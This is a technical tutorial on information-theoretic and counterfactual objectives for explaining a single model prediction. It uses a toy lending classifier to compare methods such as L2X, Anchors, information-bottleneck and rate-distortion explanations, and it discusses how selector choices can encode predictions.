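# Information-theoretic and counterfactual objectives for explaining a single model prediction

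## Two questions to ask about one prediction

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as an approval or a label. A modern model may combine millions of internal numbers to do this, and listing them would not give anyone a usable reason for a particular prediction. Local explanation methods produce a short statement of why one input led to one prediction, rather than explaining the whole model.

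An Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked about the rating, the company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision. The national court may also find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in those data would have led to a different result. Giving her a complex formula does not meet the duty, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

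The ruling touches on two questions that researchers had made precise some years earlier: which part of the input carries the information about the outcome, and what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Methods built on the *information objective* select a small subset of the input whose values reveal as much as possible about the model's prediction. Methods built on the *counterfactual objective* find a small change to the input that makes the model give a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. This explanation shows how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without describing the model's inner workings.

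### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A *feature* is one component of the input, such as a column in a table, a word, or a patch of an image. A *model* is a function $f$ that assigns an output $f(x)$, its *prediction*, to every input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features. Many models return probabilities over several classes instead of a single class. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which one class has probability 1.

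*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1. It returns class 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1, and class 0 otherwise. The classifier could represent a lender who approves anyone with both a steady job ($x_1$) and a guarantor ($x_2$), and anyone with collateral ($x_3$). The prediction to be explained is for an applicant with a job but no guarantor or collateral, so the input is (1,0,0) and the lender refuses. We also assume that all eight possible inputs are equally likely.

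| Features that differ from (1,0,0) | Refused (class 0) | Approved (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | **(1,0,0)** | – |
| one | (0,0,0) | (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) |
| two | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) |
| three | – | (0,1,1) |

We can answer the counterfactual question from this table alone. Changing $x_2$ alone gives (1,1,0) and changing $x_3$ alone gives (1,0,1), both of which are in class 1. Changing $x_1$ alone gives (0,0,0), which is still in class 0. The applicant would therefore have received the loan with either a guarantor or collateral, and would still have been refused without the job.

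### Surprise, entropy and information

The information question needs a way to measure how much a fact reveals. Information theory starts from the *surprise* of an event, also known as its pointwise entropy:

$$h(y) = -\log_2 p(y)$$

The rarer the event, the larger the surprise. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin landing heads carries exactly one. Three of the eight inputs are in class 0, so an observer who knows the classifier but has not yet seen the input gives class 0 a probability of 3/8 and a surprise of 1.415 bits. Class 1, at 5/8, has a surprise of 0.678 bits. *Entropy* is the average surprise over all outcomes:

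$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y)$$

Here it comes to 0.954 bits, which is how uncertain the observer is, on average, about the class of a random input. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of another variable reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the observer knows $X$. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. In the toy lender, the mutual information with the decision is 0.549 bits for collateral ($x_3$) and 0.049 bits each for the job and the guarantor.

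These are averages over all applicants, though, and the refused applicant asked about one decision. The matching quantity for a single case is *pointwise mutual information*, the drop in surprise about this outcome on learning this fact:

$$i(x;y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = h(y) - h(y \mid x)$$

Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, trace the single-case quantity to Woodward and Davies and to Fano, early information theorists who derived it from first principles and treated the average as secondary. The next table applies the formula to the refusal. Each row shows how many inputs remain possible once the observer knows some of the applicant's true values.

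| What the observer learns | Inputs left | Of these, class 0 | Probability of class 0 | Information about the refusal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0 |
| $x_3 = 0$ | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | +1.000 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | +0.415 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | −0.585 |
| $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | +0.415 |
| $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | +0.415 |
| $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1.415 |

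The negative entry is correct. A steady job counts in an applicant's favour, so an observer who learns of it finds the refusal more surprising. Finn and Lizier call such a fact *misinformative* about the outcome, and explain the sign by the possibilities the fact rules out. Learning $x_3 = 0$ removes four inputs, all in class 1, so every exclusion makes a refusal more likely. Learning $x_1 = 1$ also removes four inputs, but two of them are in class 0, which leaves only one of the original three refusals. Averaged over both classes, even $x_1 = 1$ yields slightly positive information (0.051 bits), which is why mutual information does not show that a fact can mislead in a particular case.

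The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ also have the same average, 0.049 bits, because the rule treats them symmetrically, but for this applicant they differ by a full bit. A feature's overall relevance can likewise differ from its role in one prediction. *Null importance* (2026) gives two statistical definitions of an irrelevant feature: its mutual information with the response is zero, or that mutual information is zero conditional on all other features. No feature of the toy lender is irrelevant under either definition, because each one determines the decision for some applicant. Yet $x_1$ adds nothing to the explanation of this refusal once $x_2$ and $x_3$ are included.

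Pointwise information adds up along a chain of facts if each fact is measured given the earlier ones. Learning $x_3 = 0$ gives 1 bit, and then learning $x_2 = 0$ gives the remaining 0.415. The information a fact provides can change with its place in the chain. Learning the job gives −0.585 bits on its own, but 0 bits to an observer who already knows that there is no guarantor. The information objective therefore scores whole subsets of features, because adding separate scores for single features can give the wrong total.

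### Sufficient and necessary

The best pair in the table, $x_2 = 0$ with $x_3 = 0$, consists of the same two features whose change flips the class. They enter the two answers differently, and the words *sufficient* and *necessary* name the difference. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define them for a model's output in plain terms. A set of feature values is sufficient if the output stays the same whatever the other features are. It is necessary if changing it, with everything else held in place, changes the output. The absence of a guarantor and the absence of collateral are jointly sufficient for the refusal, and neither is sufficient alone. Each of them is necessary on its own. (Formal work on explanation calls the pair a sufficient subset and each single feature a contrastive subset.)

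"Necessary" has an older meaning that gives a different answer here. In logic, $x$ is necessary for $y$ if $y$ never occurs without $x$, and the natural probabilistic version is $P(x \mid y)$ (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021, *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*). Every refused input has $x_3 = 0$, so this probability is 1 for the lack of collateral, which is necessary for refusal. Only two of the three refused inputs have $x_2 = 0$, because an applicant with a guarantor but neither job nor collateral, (0,1,0), is also refused. The lack of a guarantor is therefore not necessary for refusals in general, but it is necessary for this one in the sense that supplying a guarantor would have reversed it. A counterfactual explanation uses this narrower meaning, which applies to a single case.

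Mothilal and Tan argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary feature values, while methods that score each feature's importance tend to favor sufficient ones, and that a good explanation should be both necessary and sufficient. In their experiments on income and credit data, the features that LIME and SHAP, two popular scoring methods, ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. For a model that predicted hospital admission from a dataset with more than 200 features, the methods ranked different features highest: triage features for a counterfactual method, the patient's chief complaint for LIME, and demographic features for SHAP.

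### What each answer takes for granted

Both answers rest on an assumption from outside the model. For the information objective, it is a probability distribution over inputs. Suppose that only one applicant in ten has collateral, so that $x_3 = 1$ has probability 1/10 instead of 1/2, with the other two features as before. The probability of refusal is now 0.675. Because few applicants have collateral, learning that this one has none gives only 0.152 bits, while learning that there is no guarantor still gives 0.415. The ranking of the two features has reversed, although the lender's rule is the same. Only the certain case is unaffected, since $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$ together force a refusal under any distribution.

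The change in the population does not affect the flips, but the counterfactual objective does depend on what counts as a small change. Ignatiev and colleagues consider the Hamming distance, which is the number of features that differ, so adding a guarantor and adding collateral each count as one change. A person who could find a guarantor within a week but would need ten years to save up collateral would not consider those changes equally small. Numerical features make the comparison harder, because £1,000 of income and one year of age have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues include the "closest possible world" in their definition but leave the choice of distance open. They suggest that the distance should reflect, among other things, whether a person can change the feature, and that several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the single nearest one.

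### Explaining the model or explaining the data

"Information about the outcome" is still ambiguous, because the outcome can be what the model predicted or what is true. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) takes the response $Y$ from the model, so the features it selects are informative about what the model predicts. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses the label in the data, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or a common cold. If the model makes mistakes, the features that are informative about its prediction can differ from those that are informative about the label.

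An explanation based on information depends on the data as well as the model, even when its target is the model's output. Suppose the toy lender's applicants have a fourth feature, $x_4$, which always equals $x_3$ in the population but which the lender's rule does not use. Learning $x_4 = 0$ then gives 1 bit about the refusal, the same as learning $x_3 = 0$, but changing $x_4$ alone does not affect the decision. An explanation based on information can therefore name a feature that the model does not use, while a minimal flip cannot include one.

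Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, met the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which share a prediction out among the features by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. When their calculation kept the correlations in the data, body mass index received credit for predictions of a model that had no access to it. When the calculation broke those correlations, it received none. (How to fill in the features outside a group is a problem in its own right.)

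They conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose, and support this with two tests. In the first, they set loan applicants' features to the average value, one at a time, in order of attributed importance. Following the ranking that ignored correlations lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic of a linear model, so the test mainly confirms that someone who wants to change a particular model's output should look at the features it uses. In the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 causal genes among 1,000, and the ranking that accounted for correlations recovered more of the 40. That ranking is more useful to a biologist who wants to find the causal genes and doesn't care which of several correlated genes one fitted model relies on.

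Recent work treats the two as separate questions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated, because it found that rankings shifted most for pairs such as latitude and longitude. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) addresses users who have the data and the predictions but cannot query the model, so they can explain only the data. The basic counterfactual objective explains the model, because the model's response to the changed input determines whether a change counts. The information objective describes the model's behavior on a given population.

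Five properties matter when comparing the two objectives. Brevity is how few features an explanation mentions. Compute is the amount of computation needed to find it. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what the model uses. Stability is whether similar inputs, or repeated runs, give similar explanations. Practical use is what a person can do with the explanation. Wachter and colleagues name three uses: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better one.

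## Selecting the part of the input that informs about the prediction

The toy lender has only eight possible inputs, so a table is enough to find the two facts that best account for a refusal. A film review of a few hundred words has far too many subsets of words to list in a table, so *Learning to Explain* (Chen et al.) trains a neural network to pick the subset. Researchers still use this method, L2X, as a baseline for newer ones.

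### The best subset for one input

A *selector* $\mathcal{E}$ looks at an input $x$ and returns a subset $S$ of its features. We write $x_S$ for the values of those features. The aim of L2X is to find the selector whose subsets carry the most information about the model's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} \; I(X_S;Y) \quad \text{where } S=\mathcal{E}(X) \text{ and } |S|=k$$

The user sets $k$, the number of features in every explanation. The selector can choose different features for different inputs, whereas ordinary feature selection uses one subset for the whole dataset.

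In the toy lender example, a one-feature explanation gives more information if the feature can vary with the input. If the explanation must always show the same feature, the best choice is collateral, which gives 0.549 bits on average. A selector that can choose a different feature for each input still shows collateral for seven of the eight inputs. The exception is (1,1,0), an applicant approved without collateral. Showing the lack of collateral would suggest a refusal, so the selector shows the job or the guarantor instead. This raises the average to 0.747 bits.

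Theorem 1 of *Learning to Explain* describes the best selector one input at a time:

$$\mathcal{E}^*(x) = \arg\min_{S} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p(Y \mid x_S)} \,\Big|\, x\right]$$

The quantity inside the brackets is a code length. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability $p$ a code word of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so likelier outcomes get shorter code words. When a sender who knows the model's prediction transmits it to someone who has seen only $x_S$, the best subset makes the message shortest on average.

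In the University of Vienna master's thesis *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, Karner (2026) found that the proof does not account for what the choice of subset can itself reveal about the prediction. The theorem holds if the objective counts only the information in the selected values.

For a deterministic model the formula becomes simpler. The prediction for $x$ is certain to be $f(x)$, so there is nothing to average over, and the code length is

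$$-\log_2 P\big(f(X)=f(x) \mid X_S=x_S\big)$$

Minimizing this code length means maximizing the probability of the same prediction given the selected values. For the refused applicant, the code length is 2 bits given the job, 1 bit given no guarantor, 0.415 bits given no collateral, and 0 bits given neither a guarantor nor collateral. Subtracting each number from 1.415 bits, the surprise of a refusal, gives the pointwise information calculated earlier.

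Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call the same probability *precision* in their method, Anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for the input, such as "no guarantor and no collateral, therefore refused". Its precision is the probability that the model gives the same prediction to other inputs that satisfy the rule, and its *coverage* is the share of inputs that satisfy it. Anchors searches for the rule with the most coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 95%, the refused applicant's anchor needs both facts and covers two of the eight inputs. At 70%, the lack of collateral is enough, and the rule has a precision of 75% and covers four inputs. Unlike L2X, which maximizes precision for an explanation of fixed length, Anchors sets a minimum precision and lets the length vary.

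### A lower bound that networks can maximize

Neither form of the objective is easy to compute for a large model. Finding $p(Y \mid x_S)$ means averaging the model's predictions over all inputs that share the values $x_S$, and a dataset of film reviews may contain only one review with a given set of ten words. Chen and colleagues therefore maximize a lower bound.

The derivation starts by splitting the mutual information into two terms:

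$$I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(Y \mid X_S)\right]$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ depends on the model and the population, so the selector can affect only the second term. Now replace the unknown $p$ with any guess $q$. For given values $x_S$, the expected loss from using the guess is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(Y \mid x_S)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y \mid x_S)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 0$$

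$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. It follows that

$$I(X_S;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y \mid X_S)\right]$$

Both a better guess and a more informative subset raise the right-hand side, so one training run can improve both. In the toy lender example, suppose the selector always shows collateral and $q$ gives a 60% chance of refusal without collateral instead of the true 75%. The bound is then 0.513 bits, slightly below the true value of 0.549 bits.

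In L2X, a *predictor network* makes the guess. It receives the input with the unselected features set to zero and returns class probabilities. The same network is used for every subset, because a separate one for each would be impractical when there are 211,876 ways to choose just four of 49 image patches. A *selector network* receives the whole input and returns a score for each feature.

Training the selector raises a further problem. A small change in its scores either leaves the subset as it was or swaps one feature for another, and gradient-based training cannot learn from such jumps. L2X smooths them with the *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation. The scores give each feature $i$ a probability $p_i$. For each feature the method draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise $G_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$. The feature with the largest $\ln p_i + G_i$ is then a random draw with exactly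 the probabilities $p_i$. The relaxation replaces this winner with a set of weights:

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\left((\ln p_i + G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\ln p_j + G_j)/\tau\right)}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$, almost all the weight falls on the winner, but every weight still changes smoothly with the scores. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1. To select $k$ features, they draw $k$ of these weight vectors and keep the largest weight that each feature received. Two draws can land on the same feature, so the resulting soft mask $V$ sometimes picks out fewer than $k$. The two networks then train together on

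$$\max_{\theta,\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid X)\,\log g_\alpha(V \odot X)_y\right]$$

Here $g_\alpha$ is the predictor, $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters, which determine $V$, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its weight. Training requires inputs and the model's output for each, but not true labels or access to the model's internals.

After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the $k$ features with the highest scores. This takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and SHAP query the model thousands of times for each input. In Chen and colleagues' timing test on 10,000 inputs, L2X was much faster than both, even with its training time included. For a handful of inputs, training a selector may not be worthwhile.

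### What the first experiments measured

The best-known test of L2X used IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words. The model to be explained, a convolutional network, laberied reviews positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and L2X selected ten words from each review. Chen and colleagues masked all the other words with zero padding and ran the original model again. Its label stayed the same for 90.8% of the reviews, a share they call *post-hoc accuracy*.

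They also showed the ten words to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to infer the review's sentiment. Over 500 reviews, the answers matched the model's label in 84.4% of cases. They counted a review in neither class when people found its words neutral. In a second test, L2X chose one sentence per review to explain a different network. That sentence preserved the model's label in 84% to 85% of cases, and people inferred the label from it in 77.4%.

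For images of handwritten 3s and 8s from the MNIST dataset, the features were 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The classifier had an accuracy of 99.7%, and four patches were enough to reproduce its label for 95.8% of the test images.

These results show that a short selection can preserve a prediction, but post-hoc accuracy is not the precision in Theorem 1. Precision averages over the values that the missing features could have taken, while post-hoc accuracy is measured with all of them set to zero. In the toy lender, zero means no job, no guarantor and no collateral. If we keep only the refused applicant's job and set the rest to zero, we get the original input (1,0,0), which the lender refuses. The job therefore preserves the prediction even though its precision is only 25%. An empty explanation does too, because the lender also refuses (0,0,0). MNIST has a similar problem, since zero is the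 background color and blanking the left side of an 8 leaves something close to a 3. Chen and colleagues also report the IMDB and MNIST scores for L2X alone, without a comparison to randomly chosen words or patches.

### Charging for information instead of features

L2X gives every input an explanation of the same length. Setting $k=2$ is right for the refused applicant, but for someone approved on collateral alone it adds a fact that contributes nothing. An alternative is to penalize each feature and let the length vary. With a penalty of 0.5 bits per feature, the refused applicant's explanation contains only the lack of collateral, because adding the lack of a guarantor shortens the code by only 0.415 bits. With a penalty of 0.3 bits, it contains both. The explanation for the person approved on collateral contains one feature under either penalty.

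The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced around 2000, puts the price on information itself. It looks for a compressed version $Z$ of the input that maximizes

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The first term rewards information about the outcome and the second charges $\beta$ for each bit taken from the input. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, applied this to image classifiers by adding noise inside the network. At a chosen layer they replaced each activation $R$ with a mixture:

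$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the activation's usual mean and variance. The activation passes unchanged at $\lambda=1$ and is replaced entirely by noise at $\lambda=0$. The method adjusts $\lambda$ at every position to minimize the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the information that gets through. An activation one standard deviation above its mean, mixed in equal parts with noise, counts as 0.64 bits of information.

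Adding up the bits at each position gives a heatmap. In one photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero. These values are upper bounds on the true information, so the network can do without a region that has zero bits. But Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use that region without added noise. If a picture contains several objects of the same class, the method may also discard some of them as redundant.

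They compared the method with ten others on two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test replaced image tiles, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves. Another measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. The bottleneck scored best in five of the six settings and was 0.004 behind the best method in the sixth. Its largest lead was in the box test on ResNet-50, where it scored 0.620 and the next best method scored 0.468. That test measures agreement with people about where the object is, and a faithful explanation may not agree with them if the network relies on the background.

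Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) combined the bottleneck with L2X in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*. Their method, VIBI, keeps the selector, the predictor and a fixed $k$, and adds a penalty on the information that the explanation shares with the input. They argue that the number of features in an explanation does not account for redundancy. For a review that repeats the word "great", the explanations "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" both have two words, but the second avoids the repetition.

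The penalty that VIBI uses in training does not directly account for repeated words. Bang and colleagues cannot compute the information term, so they replace it with an upper bound that compares the selection probabilities with a fixed reference distribution. If the reference treats all positions alike, selecting "great" twice incurs the same penalty as selecting two different words with the same probabilities. Any preference for variety must then come from the other term, which measures information about the prediction, because a repeated word usually adds little of it.

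### Fixing the tolerated error, or training the classifier to explain itself

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, borrowed from the theory of lossy compression, which asks how short a description can be for a given error. They keep the features in $S$ at their actual values, draw the others from a fill-in distribution, and call the result $y$. The distortion is the expected change in the classifier's score $\Phi$:

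$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\big)^2\right]$$

The explanation is the smallest subset whose distortion stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

When the model outputs only 0 or 1, the distortion is half the probability that the prediction changes. A limit on distortion is then equivalent to a minimum precision, as in Anchors. For the refused applicant, keeping no features gives a distortion of 5/16, keeping the lack of collateral gives 1/8, and keeping both lacks gives 0. A limit below 1/8 therefore requires keeping two features, and a limit from 1/8 up to 5/16 requires keeping one.

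The fill-in distribution does not depend on the values in $S$, so this method gives no credit to $x_4$, the unused copy of collateral from the previous section. Rate-distortion explanations therefore reflect the model more, and the data less, than L2X explanations do.

Macdonald and colleagues proved that the smallest subset is very hard to find in general. Deciding whether any subset of a given size reaches the required precision is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. Approximation does not help much. Returning all $d$ features gives a subset at most $d$ times as large as the smallest, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. These worst-case results do not rule out good answers for particular models.

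In practice, the method gives each feature a weight $s_i$ between 0 and 1, mixes the feature with random noise according to that weight, and minimizes $D(s)+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$, where $\lVert s\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights. The penalty applies to the size of the mask rather than to bits, which is how Schulz and colleagues distinguish the method from their own. To avoid sampling, Macdonald and colleagues approximate the signal in each layer as Gaussian and pass its mean and variance through the network. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a later version that limits the number of features instead of using a penalty, and *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the method to audio and to simulations of urban environments.

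All the methods so far explain a model that already exists. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had earlier built the selection into the classifier. A *generator* picks pieces of the text, called a *rationale*, and an *encoder* predicts the label from those pieces. With $z_t=1$ if the rationale includes word $t$ and 0 otherwise, the training objective is

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|\right]$$

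The first term is the prediction error, $\lambda_1$ is the penalty for each selected word, and $\lambda_2$ is the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favors whole phrases over scattered words. The method doesn't require training data with marked rationales. On reviews that rate several aspects of a product, its selections matched people's markings much better than those of a baseline that used attention weights.

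Since the encoder receives only the rationale, the rest of the text can affect the prediction only through the generator's choice of rationale. However, the target $y$ is the true label, so a rationale can consist of words that merely tend to occur with that label. The method also cannot explain an existing classifier.

| Method | Set in advance | What the method optimizes | How it finds the explanation |
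|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | number of features | information about the prediction | trained selector |
| Anchors | minimum precision | coverage of the rule | search for each input |
| Noise bottleneck | price per bit | classification loss plus price | fit to each image, or trained network |
| VIBI | number of features and price per bit | information about the prediction minus price | trained selector |
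| Rate-distortion | tolerated error, price or number of features | size of the subset, or distortion | fit to each input |
| Rationales | prices per word and per switch | prediction error plus prices | selector trained with the classifier |

None of these settings has a natural value. A limit on the number of features is the easiest to explain to a user, while a minimum precision is the most useful for judging how far to trust the explanation.

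### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (Tan, 2025) keeps the fixed $k$ and the Gumbel-softmax step but changes the objective to $I(X_S;Y\mid X_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of unselected features. For a deterministic model this equals $H(Y\mid X_{\bar S})$, the uncertainty about the prediction that remains when only the unselected features are known. In the toy lender it is 0.75 bits for collateral and 0.25 bits each for the job and the guarantor. Unlike L2X, which favors features that determine the prediction by themselves, this method favors features that the others cannot replace, which brings it closer to the counterfactual question.

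The measure can miss a feature that the model uses, even though Tan presents it as causal. When the copy $x_4$ is present, the observer can infer collateral from it, so the score of collateral alone drops to zero.

The new method's measured gains over L2X depend on the dataset. On MNIST 3s and 8s, its post-hoc accuracy was 95.1% with four patches, against 94.0% for L2X, and 98.4% with eight patches, against 97.9%. The gap was wider on color photographs of birds and trucks. With 40% of the pixels, the new method preserved the label in 78.5% of cases and L2X in 66.1%. With 20% of the pixels, the figures were 60.8% and 51.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two classes.

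Karner instead conditions the information on what the user already knows. For example, a user who knows that the applicant has no collateral would learn about the missing guarantor next. In tests with simulated users, exact solutions of this objective were informative for a wide range of prior knowledge. No one has yet tested whether real users benefit.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) makes the strongest gains in selecting the right features. Its selector gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes the feature with a value drawn at random from the data. This resembles the rate-distortion mixture, but a trained network produces the weights. A feature counts as selected if its weight exceeds 0.5, so the number of selected features can vary from input to input. The penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows during training, so the network can learn to predict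 before it is pushed to select fewer features. Using random values instead of zeros also makes it harder for the selector to pass hidden signals to the predictor.

Ellinson and colleagues compared Hide&Seek with L2X and two methods published between them. INVASE (2019) dropped the fixed $k$ and trained its selector by reinforcement learning, and REAL-x (2021) trained the predictor first, on random subsets of the features. The tests used artificial data with eleven features, where the researchers knew which ones determined the label. In the three hardest datasets, the sign of the eleventh feature decides which of two formulas applies. The table shows the percentage of relevant features that each method found, followed by the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant.

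| Method | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 | 5 seconds |
| REAL-x | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| INVASE | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| L2X | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 | 3 seconds |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to L2X, which had to return five features for every input, although about half the inputs in datasets 4 and 5 have only three relevant ones. The lead over REAL-x and INVASE does not have this problem, since both can vary the number of features. On a simpler dataset, where the label depends on the product of two features, L2X found only 30% of the relevant features, while random choice would find 18%. Chen and colleagues had reported that L2X tied for the best result on nearly the same problem, so the low score may come partly from how the network was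 trained.

Hide&Seek's advantage is less consistent on correlated data. Ellinson and colleagues took real credit card records, in which monthly bills and payments are correlated, and generated labels from the same formulas. Hide&Seek again did best on the three hardest datasets, but on one of the simpler ones it found 67% of the relevant features while INVASE found all of them. When the task was to predict which customers had actually defaulted, the two methods were equally accurate.

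## How the choice of features can give away the prediction

When an explanation of the toy lender is limited to one feature, the selector with the shortest average code length shows collateral for every input except (1,1,0). The table groups the inputs by the feature shown, on the assumption that the selector picks the job over the guarantor for (1,1,0).

| Inputs | Class | Feature shown | Probability of the class given the value alone | Probability given the value and the selector's choice |
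|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) | 0 | $x_3=0$ | 3/4 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | $x_1=1$ | 3/4 | 1 |
| the four inputs with $x_3=1$ | 1 | $x_3=1$ | 1 | 1 |

The lender refuses three of the four inputs with no collateral, so $x_3=0$ makes a refusal 75% likely. But the selector never shows $x_3=0$ for the fourth input, which belongs to class 1, so a reader who knows how the selector works can be certain of a refusal on seeing that value. The extra certainty comes from the job and the guarantor, which the selector used but left out of the explanation.

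This is *encoding*, in which the choice of features gives information about the prediction beyond what the selected values provide. The values alone carry 0.747 bits on average about the lender's decision, while the values and the choice together carry all 0.954 bits. The jointly trained predictor network in L2X can learn to use this extra information. With hidden features set to zero, it would receive (0,0,0) for every refusal and either (1,0,0) or (0,0,1) for every approval, so it could give the right class with full confidence each time. But (1,0,0) is also the refused applicant's real input, and this network would have learned to treat it as an approval.

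### One feature can stand for the class

The toy selector at least shows features that matter to the decision. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can reward selections that have nothing to do with the selected values. Their first lemma covers methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalize each selected feature. If the input determines the class, and there are no more classes than features, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

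The proof treats the selection as a code. By selecting exactly one of $d$ features, the selector can signal up to $d$ classes. It can classify the input itself and show a different feature for each class, so the predictor only has to learn which feature stands for which class. In the toy lender, the selector could show the job for every refusal and the guarantor for every approval, whatever their values. The proof assumes that the predictor can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. The objective favors this code because it penalizes each extra feature, and selecting more would not improve the prediction.

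The choice of features can also encode how confident the model is. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are more than 307,000 ways to select at most two of them, and each selection could represent a different set of class probabilities.

The second lemma concerns *control-flow features*, whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. Cardiac imaging is informative if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A selector that shows the cardiac image for some patients and the X-ray for others therefore already reveals whether troponin is abnormal. Showing troponin as well would add a feature without improving accuracy, so the best solution leaves it out. A doctor would then see the relevant image but not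 the troponin result that made it relevant.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

Both problems arise because the predictor learns from the selector's own choices. Jethani and colleagues instead train it on subsets that they draw at random:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log q_\theta(y \mid x_R)\right]$$

Each feature has an even chance of belonging to $R$, whatever the input. The pattern of hidden features therefore carries no information about the class, and the network's best prediction for every subset is $p(y \mid x_R)$. Given only $x_3=0$, it predicts a refusal with 75% probability, regardless of how the selector works. A selector that shows the job for every refusal gains nothing, because this network has not learned to infer the class from which features are shown.

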